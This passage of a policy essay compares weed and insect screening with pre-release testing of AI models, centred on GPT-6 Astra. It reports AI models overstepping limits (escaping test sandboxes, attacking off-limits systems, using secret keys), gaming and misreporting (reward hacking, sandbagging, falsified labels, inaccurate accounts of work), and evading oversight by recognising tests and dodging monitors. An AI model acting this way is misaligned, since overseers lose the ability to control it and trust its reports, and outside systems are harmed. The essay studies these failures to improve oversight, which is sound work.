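This suggests that officials could use a much shorter questionnaire, and Lonsdale cites other research in which cutting most of the questions made little difference to accuracy. But the 71% measures only agreement with the WRA, not how often either version is right. The more useful finding is that the model did not first divide plants by whether they had a record as weeds elsewhere. Weber and colleagues take this to mean that the WRA can flag plants with no history of weediness, which a list of known weeds could not do.

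The plants that need further evaluation have been a problem from the start. Officials could grow them in a trial, but Smith warned that this would be slow and expensive, and hazardous if done in Australia. Smith recommended dropping the category and rating every plant either "accept" or "reject". The secondary screen gives many of these plants one of those two ratings but can leave others undecided.

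Border screening also doesn't cover plants already in the country. *An environmental weed risk assessment model for Australian forage improvement programs* (2008) notes that no national system was in use for assessing plants after entry, so breeders could develop a hardier variety of a foreign grass without a comparable check. Australia has since developed a national protocol of 24 questions for ranking weeds inside the country. The paper also credits the 1997 procedures with ensuring that few high-risk species now enter Australia, but this is less informative than it seems, because species count as high-risk based on the WRA itself.

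### The plants that never arrived

The number of plants refused can't show how well the WRA works, although *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* calls it highly successful. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* argues that only comparing predictions with actual outcomes can establish how reliable a method is. Nobody can observe whether a refused plant would have become a weed in Australia. If officials turned away 300 plants and no new weed appeared, they could have kept out 300 weeds or none. The same problem applies to refused insects, although researchers can keep studying an insect in its native range.

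Accepted plants are easier to check. Suppose botanists followed up the 460 or so that Australia had allowed in by 2003. At a base rate of 2%, we would expect about nine of them to be weeds if there had been no screening. If the botanists found none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.65%, using the same formula as for a host-range test with no attacks. That would be good evidence that accepted plants are safer than average, but only if the plants had had enough time to spread. The botanists still wouldn't know how many of the refused plants were harmless.

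The best evidence about the plants that Australia refuses would probably come from abroad. Many of them are likely to be on sale in places with similar climates, such as California or South Africa, and researchers could see how many become weeds there. They would have to count only plants that became weeds after the assessment, because the WRA already uses a plant's earlier record in other countries. The answer would still be approximate, because a plant can behave differently in a new country.

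The most direct test would be to admit a random sample of rejected plants and see how many become weeds. Officials would be right to refuse, since a weed that escaped from the experiment might never be eradicated. A safer test would compare accepted plants that scored just below the cut-off with those that scored far below it. If the score works, more of the plants near the cut-off should become weeds. This would test the ranking of accepted plants, but it couldn't show how plants above the cut-off would behave.

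Smith's first priority for future research was to use import records to work out how often newly introduced plants become weeds in Australia. Screening has made that harder for recent imports, because it keeps out the plants most likely to become weeds. Researchers can still use plants that arrived before 1997, but those came from different places and for different purposes. Early settlers brought many crop and pasture plants from Europe and the Mediterranean, while most of the plants introduced in the 25 years before Smith's thesis were ornamentals, mainly from Africa and the Americas.

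## How are AI models assessed before release, and what has that missed?

AI developers can compare their predictions about a model with what happens after release, which officials who refuse a plant cannot do. However, developers have seldom published such comparisons.

The AI models discussed here are large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and write answers to requests. With the right tools, they can also browse the web, run code and work on a task for hours. Pre-deployment assessment is the testing and review of a model before release. Developers test whether the model could help someone cause a disaster, and compare the results with danger thresholds they have set. They also test its behaviour, for example whether it ignores restrictions or misreports its work. Outside organisations often run their own tests, and the developer publishes a summary of the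 results in a document called a system card.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

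OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each risk, the policy defines a High and a Critical level. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but was below High in AI research.

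Deciding a model's risk level from its test scores takes some judgment. For the High level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with those of human experts. On a virology test, Astra scored 56%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored about 31%. Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High, as a precaution. Astra didn't reach the mark on any of the four tests for the Critical level, three of which were new. OpenAI based the new marks partly on a survey of 14 experts and concedes that they are difficult to set.

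A model that reaches a threshold can still be released, but only with stronger safeguards. For Astra, these included training to refuse dangerous requests, software that screens conversations, and limits on who can use its most advanced cyber functions. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic, a rival developer, also varies its safeguards by user. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on the form for general use.

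Developers can also change their own thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic made its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to reach. The old wording covered a model that could significantly help attackers, while the new wording requires a model that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. The objection seems right about the wording, because a model could significantly help attackers without replacing a specialist.

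#### Tests of behaviour

OpenAI compared Astra's behaviour with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the released product.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted as a trap during a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
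| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so it cannot have trained the model on them, which makes the improvement more convincing. But six days after the release, the company added a warning to the card that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

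The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a test similar to the trap and got a much less reassuring result. It gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks. Both tests measure whether a model stuck on a hard cyber problem will attack something off limits, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor therefore depends partly on which tests one counts.

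### What the law requires

No public authority had to approve Astra's release. The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need a licence to release a model, and the code of practice that explains how to comply is voluntary.

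California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers choose their own thresholds. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

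The main new federal commitment is a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and no court can enforce it.

### Tests that fail to draw out what a model can do

OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, extra training or longer runs might reveal more. The way testers count refusals can also change the verdict. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% mark, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, but a tester who ignored refusals would have concluded that Astra fell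 short of the mark.

Test results also depend on how much effort testers put in. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own specialists let Astra work for much longer, with up to 64 helper copies of the model, and it compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to compromise a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to compromise the official release. The targets differed, so effort may not explain all of the difference between Irregular's and OpenAI's results. Still, anyone relying on Irregular's result alone could easily have placed Astra below the Critical threshold.

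Some low scores are hard to interpret. On one protein test, Astra scored 0% and its predecessor 7.6%, although Astra did as well or better on most of the other biology tests. OpenAI has retired that test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a computer variable. Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in its training data.

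A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do so when instructed, and that its monitors would probably not catch this reliably.

### Models that recognise a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search this text for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI reports several such measurements, including some by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception.

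| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, second-highest reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, second-highest reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, highest reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
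| The real coding work behind the simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

These figures include only suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra can do more than earlier models without writing anything. AISI estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems equivalent to 31 minutes of work with no written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that the 31-minute estimate may be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

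A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Transformer, a news site, raised the concern that Astra might be faking good behaviour to pass. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

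Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it correctly identified as fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI reasonably cautions against assuming this, because in earlier security incidents models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their instructions. AISI is running further experiments to measure how much Astra's behavior changes when it believes its surroundings are fake.

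### Comparing predictions with use

Few studies compare predictions made before a release with how the model then behaved. The most direct is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write another. An automated grader measured how often the new replies contained misbehaviour, and the researchers used that rate as their forecast. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

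For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated their forecasting method after the model's release. They made their forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. This comparison is probably based on fewer than 30 cases, because the usual tests covered only nine kinds of misbehaviour.

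The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed a lot, but for only three of the nine whose rates had changed little. That is useful because a safety team mostly wants to know about changes, but the team can't tell in advance which behaviours will change.

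The largest error was for a behaviour called "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward a model receives in training. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the working environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers may be able to remove much of the extra error by making the simulated tools more realistic.

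The study provides little evidence about harms that the grader misses, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. It also left out business customers, coding products and conversations with attached files. Outsiders could repeat a version of it using public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

#### The forecast for Astra

OpenAI used a similar method on 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The flagged cases included using a secret key without permission and changing a safeguard to complete a task. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

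A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it could come from how misbehaviour was measured. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. The monitor could therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

Neither model's replies received a flag in the most severe category, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. The true rate of such flags could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks, by the formula used earlier for host-range tests with no attacks. A widely used model could complete 18,000 tasks quickly. The forecast also applies to OpenAI's staff, who may use the model differently from its customers.

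### Harm before release

Assessment before release can't protect outsiders from harm during the assessment itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the models were trying to complete their assignment. Another OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

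After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It began monitoring all work in which Astra used tools and required the model to pass behaviour tests before staff could use it widely. The trap in the table above also dates from this period, so it tests for a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about.

These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got past restrictions meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other use of tools for its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

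### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

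The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release even when no law requires it, and that the company has a lot of discretion. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after it reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks, but held back its successor over behaviour, for which the system card sets no pass mark. According to The Free Press Journal, the new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI would make the same decision about the next model.

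## Which lessons carry over to AI assessment?

Outsiders can check decades of decisions about beetles, moths and garden plants much more easily than they can check OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Six findings from those species decisions suggest standards for assessing AI models. The laboratory test carries over least well, because an AI model, unlike a caged insect, may hide what it can do.

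### Published comparisons

People usually compare AI with introduced species as a warning. DiscoPosse's blog post *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026) retells the story of Australia's cane toad. An essay in GeekWire lists invasive species among the features of AI at its present scale and argues that AI is now more like an environment than a product.

*Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) makes the most detailed legal comparison, between Burmese pythons, which pet owners and breeders probably released in Florida, and AI-driven robots that their owners have abandoned. In both cases the victims may have nobody to sue. Stone and Stone propose identity tags, kill switches, government certification of risky designs, and licences for inventors, manufacturers and owners. One co-author is general counsel for an AI security company, which might benefit from such rules. Stone and Stone concede that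 Florida seems to be losing its fight against the python, so it is an odd model to copy. Nobody screened the pythons before release, so the case can't show how well screening works.

In a 2026 paper, two biologists and an AI researcher warned that AI systems could start to evolve by copying themselves with variations. The variants best at surviving would then spread whether or not people wanted them. TechRadar covered the paper in *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that AI wants "nothing much". He accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thinks the paper overstates how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit prompting, though they agree that this copying did not result from evolution.

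The history of biological control gives only modest support to the worry that released organisms will evolve to use new hosts. Retests suggested that the thistle weevil *R. conicus* and the broom seed beetle had been able to use their new host plants all along. If AI models are similar, problems will come more often from abilities that models already had at release, but testers missed or underrated, than from abilities that evolve later.

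Nobody seems to have compared AI assessment with the track record of host-range tests or weed screening, so the standards proposed here are inferences from that record unless credited to a named source.

### Publish the gaps in the tests

Of the 62 unpredicted attacks by weed agents, 58 were on plants that nobody had tested. An AI developer could therefore publish a list of what it did not test, including languages, tools, kinds of user and task lengths, and explain why. If publishing some gaps would help attackers, the developer could disclose those only to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

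Such a list would make later failures more informative. Hinz and colleagues sometimes had to guess whether researchers had tested a plant, so they couldn't always tell whether a test had given the wrong result or had never been done. Readers of a system card have the same problem when the model later misbehaves in a way the card doesn't mention.

Nobody can list every untested use of a model, so developers also need a way to choose what to test. Biologists choose test plants by how closely they are related to the target weed. Hinz and colleagues found that 45% of non-target attacks were on plants in the weed's genus. The share on plants in the weed's genus or family rose from 50% before 1960 to 85% in 1991–2008, so most of the attacks that still happen are on the kinds of plants that biologists prioritize for testing.

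AI testers have no comparable guide for choosing tasks. Kinship helps biologists choose which plants to test because related plants inherit similar chemistry and structure, but two tasks that look alike to a person may not draw on the same abilities in a model. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on one protein test, which did not fit the pattern of its other biology results.

Knowing how models are related is more useful. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, so a predecessor's record is a reasonable starting point, though it can't be used to predict a change. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for developers to keep lineage records of a system's instructions, memory, tools and add-ons, and of any models merged into it. The records are meant to help control evolving AI, but they could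 also show which old test results no longer apply. Tests on English gorse pod moths were a poor guide to Portuguese ones, and two products built on the same model may differ as much if one has new tools.

### Why a cage test works on a beetle

No-choice tests on larvae usually set an upper limit on the range of plants an insect will use in the field. For the five agents in *Successes we may not have had*, the tests generally either predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that an insect won't attack a plant in the field if its larvae starve on that plant in the test.

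The equivalent for AI would be to test a model without its safeguards, with the best available tools and plenty of time. OpenAI's specialists did something like this when they let Astra work on hardened software for many hours. But OpenAI still describes its capability results as a lower bound, so they err towards understating what the model can do, the opposite of the error in the insect tests. A larva that can eat the plant will eat it because it would otherwise die, but nothing comparable forces a model to show what it can do. The model may refuse, stop early or recognise the test.

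*Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares AI agents with bacterial colonies, but notes a similar limit to the comparison, because agents can plan ahead. It therefore also compares them with insurgents, whose success depends partly on staying hidden in a much larger population. Müller and colleagues argue that testers will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find.

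Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving. If it took every run for real work, the formula for host-range tests with no attacks gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on its true rate of misbehaviour. If it recognised half the runs as tests, and always behaves well in tests it recognises, only the other 500 count as evidence and the limit rises to 0.6%. If it recognised 990, the limit is 26%. Testers who don't know how many runs the model recognised can't tell which limit applies, and extra runs help little unless they are more realistic.

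Developers should report separately the runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test, and measure how its behaviour changes when it believes a test is real. Even the separate figure may be too reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Cage tests can also miss attacks by insects. In India, for example, windblown pollen prompted the parthenium beetle to eat sunflower. A change in a model's surroundings, such as a new tool, could likewise lead to behaviour that earlier tests didn't show, so the tests are worth repeating after such a change.

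### Decide how much harm is acceptable before testing

Officials released some agents despite good reason to expect harm, including the weevil *R. conicus*, which attacked native thistles. Five insects with fairly broad diets caused 21 of the 43 cases of sustained attack that Hinz and colleagues counted. Researchers had predicted, or could have predicted, all 21, though not always how extensive the attacks would be. A written limit on acceptable harm might have prevented those cases, but better tests alone would not have.

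If the thistle programme had been required to state in advance how much seed native thistles could lose, its scientists would have had to admit how little they valued those plants, and other people could have objected. Later survey results could also have been compared with that limit. Without a limit, it is easy to look at the results and judge any loss acceptable.

AI developers already do better than the biologists of the 1960s, because several publish danger thresholds before they test a model. But these thresholds mostly cover what a model can do, not how much harm the developer would accept after release. Rana and Singh propose conditions that are easier to check. For example, a system should not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and it should pass shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance. It would be harder to agree on a limit for fraud or stolen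 data.

New Zealand's parliament set a limit for its own country when it decided that no benefit can excuse the significant displacement of a native species. An AI company that set an acceptable level of harm would be deciding for people all over the world who had no say. That is a good argument for having legislatures set the limits, even if they rely on developers for technical advice.

Müller and colleagues would leave little room for any acceptable level of risk. They argue that when society could collapse, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Taken literally, this rule could block every powerful model, since some expert will usually expect disaster. The precautionary principle they cite is milder. It says a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage, so someone still has to compare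 the costs.

### Report false alarms and what they cost

Like Australia's weed screen, software that monitors AI models for rare misbehaviour can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. A developer that publishes how much misbehaviour its monitor catches should also publish how often the monitor flags innocent work and how common misbehaviour is.

Suppose a model completes 100,000 coding tasks and seriously misbehaves in 60, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks. The monitor would raise 54 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Stopping every flagged task is worthwhile if a missed case does at least 1.9 times as much harm as wrongly interrupting a task. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the other tasks, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and a missed case would have to do 93 times as much harm to justify stopping every flagged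 task. Staff might also stop reading the alarms if so many were false.

Estimating base rates works for tasks because there are so many of them. It works less well for decisions about whole models, since few companies release the most capable ones and there is no agreed definition of a harmful release. Biologists who estimated base rates for weeds could draw on many more past introductions.

The harm from a missed case is also harder to estimate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems, like insect colonies or financial markets, in which rare failures can cascade. If a few failures cause most of the harm, an average based on past cases will probably be too low, because the worst failure may not have happened yet. A fault in a widely used model can also recur wherever people use it. Developers should therefore publish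 a range of estimates for the harm, including a plausible bad case, and show whether the decision would change within that range.

### Make monitoring a condition of release

The international standard ISPM 3 allows authorities to monitor biological control agents after release but does not require it, and people still disagree about how often these agents attack non-target species. For AI, a regulator could refuse to allow a model's release until the developer had published its forecasts and agreed who would measure the outcomes, and when.

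Some laws already require incident reports, but these are not enough on their own. Like chance sightings of a weevil on a native thistle, they show that harm has happened but not how often. A regulator also needs to know how many uses caused no harm and whether anyone was looking for harm.

A developer that hosts its model has a large advantage over a botanist in monitoring, because every request passes through its own computers. But the developer can seldom tell from a conversation what happened afterwards. A letter written for a fraudster may look like ordinary sales copy until somebody loses money, so monitoring would also need information from banks, hospitals and security companies. Customers' privacy also limits what a developer can share.

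*Interactive Alignment* suggests that the AI agents around a rogue agent could act as a distributed detection system. They might catch misbehaviour that never appears in a developer's own logs, though agents built on the same model could miss the same things.

Making monitoring a condition of release may work better for AI than for insects, because a developer can shut down a hosted model. A regulator could therefore make continued sale depend on the monitoring results.

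### Models that a developer can and can't withdraw

Customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's computers over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds.

| | Insect agent | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
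| Can the releaser stop its use? | No | No, because other people hold copies | Yes, by ending access |
| Does it cross borders? | Yes, by flying or travelling with goods | Yes, by download | Yes, but the developer can restrict access |
| Does it multiply unaided? | Yes | Not normally, since people copy it | Not normally |
| Can users alter it? | Hardly | Yes, and they can remove safeguards | Only as far as the developer allows |

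A developer should assess an open-weight release as permanent and worldwide, much as APHIS assumed the air potato beetle could reach everywhere it could live. The developer should also test the model without safeguards, because somebody will probably remove them.

AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) extends this concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that do most tasks as well as a human expert. The commentary claims that any guardrails would be effectively lost once AGI was widely released, "whether by design or by breach". That seems about right for open weights but too strong for a hosted model, whose developer can repair a safeguard that fails. But a hosted model would become much like an open one if someone stole its weights, so an assessment should cover how well the developer protects the weights.

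A clean record in the country of release would not be enough, either. Of the 67 weed agents that spread to other countries, 14 attacked non-target plants there, and only eight of those also did so in the country of first release. Hinz and colleagues accept that Caribbean governments acted legally when they released the cactus moth, but argue that they should have anticipated its spread to the United States. People in other countries can download an open-weight model immediately, so nobody has to predict its spread. For this reason, Stone and Stone want national and international rules to fit together. But for an open-weight model, consulting neighbouring countries, as ISPM 3 suggests, would mean consulting almost every government.

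Open weights are less dangerous than released insects in some ways. They do nothing until someone runs them, a large model needs expensive hardware, and people tend to abandon old models for better ones. Open weights also let outsiders test a model without asking the developer's permission.

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, such as a theft of medical records. According to Stone and Stone, one factor in classifying a system as high-risk under the EU's AI Act is how easily people can correct or reverse its outcomes, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easily reversible.

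Technical ways of recalling a model have similar limits. Stone and Stone compare kill switches with the sterilisation of animals and suggest building robots from parts that wear out. Rana and Singh want developers to be able to revoke each variant of an AI agent. These ideas could work for hosted models and some robots, but someone who fully controls downloaded weights could probably disable a switch.

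### Who prepares the evidence?

In both fields, the party that wants the release produces most of the evidence, in an importer's dossier or a developer's system card. The main difference is that a public authority usually decides whether an insect can be released, while an AI developer generally decides whether to release its own model.

Outsiders can also repeat biological tests more easily than AI tests, because they can collect the same insect again, as researchers did with the broom seed beetle. *The AI risk repository* (2024) notes that technology companies often know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do, and hold the expertise and data behind them. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. A fair standard would guarantee independent testers a minimum testing time, access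 to a version without safeguards, and the right to publish what they find.

The FAO code calls for specimen collections. AI developers could also keep an unaltered copy of every released model, with its instructions and tools, though nobody seems to have applied this idea to AI. If a model later caused harm, investigators could rerun the original tests and find out whether the tests had been wrong or the product had changed.

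Other licensing systems could serve as models. Stone and Stone point to aircraft, drugs and medical devices, which need government approval before sale. *Interactive Alignment* cites the committees at American institutions that review research with altered genetic material. It suggests that, where the risk is high enough, developers could register their protocols with an independent body, which would require stricter containment and logging as the capabilities under selection increased. Pucci (2023), in *From Biotech to AI*, asks whether biotechnology regulation could provide clues for AI.

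Requiring a licence would not by itself improve the evidence. American officials had formal powers over the weevil *R. conicus*, but they depended on a small group of scientists whose test results were almost inaccessible to outsiders. An AI regulator with no testers of its own could end up in the same position.

### The case against comparing models with insects

Host-range tests are useful partly because an insect's diet changes slowly. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and memory, which developers and users often change. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a system in which an AI agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a single run. By the end, the agent differs from the one testers would have examined at the start.

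Developers also replace models too quickly for the approval process used in biological control, which takes years. OpenAI, for example, planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra the month after Astra came out. A regulator that followed the same process would approve models after people had stopped using them. *The AI risk repository* describes policymaking as inherently slow and warns that the mismatch with the pace of AI development may leave important risks unregulated.

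Deliberate misuse is a more serious problem for the comparison. A host-range test is meant to predict what an insect will do without anyone trying to make it cause harm, but people look for ways around a model's safeguards and share the ones that work. The danger therefore depends partly on the number and skill of the attackers, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

A low failure rate also gives less protection against deliberate misuse. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard. Most ordinary users would never see it fail, but an attacker who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999^10,000) and can then reuse the method. Software security testing, in which testers try to break in, is a better model for this risk than the cage tests used on insects in biological control.

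These objections are good reasons not to apply any error rate from biological control to AI, or to treat one round of tests as settling a model's safety. They are weaker against the proposals on record-keeping and monitoring, which don't assume that a model resembles an insect. Rapid change even helps developers improve their forecasts. An insect's attacks on non-target species can take decades to appear, whereas an AI developer can compare a forecast with millions of real uses within weeks and improve its method before the next release. The developer would learn much less about misuse, because skilled attackers try to avoid being noticed.
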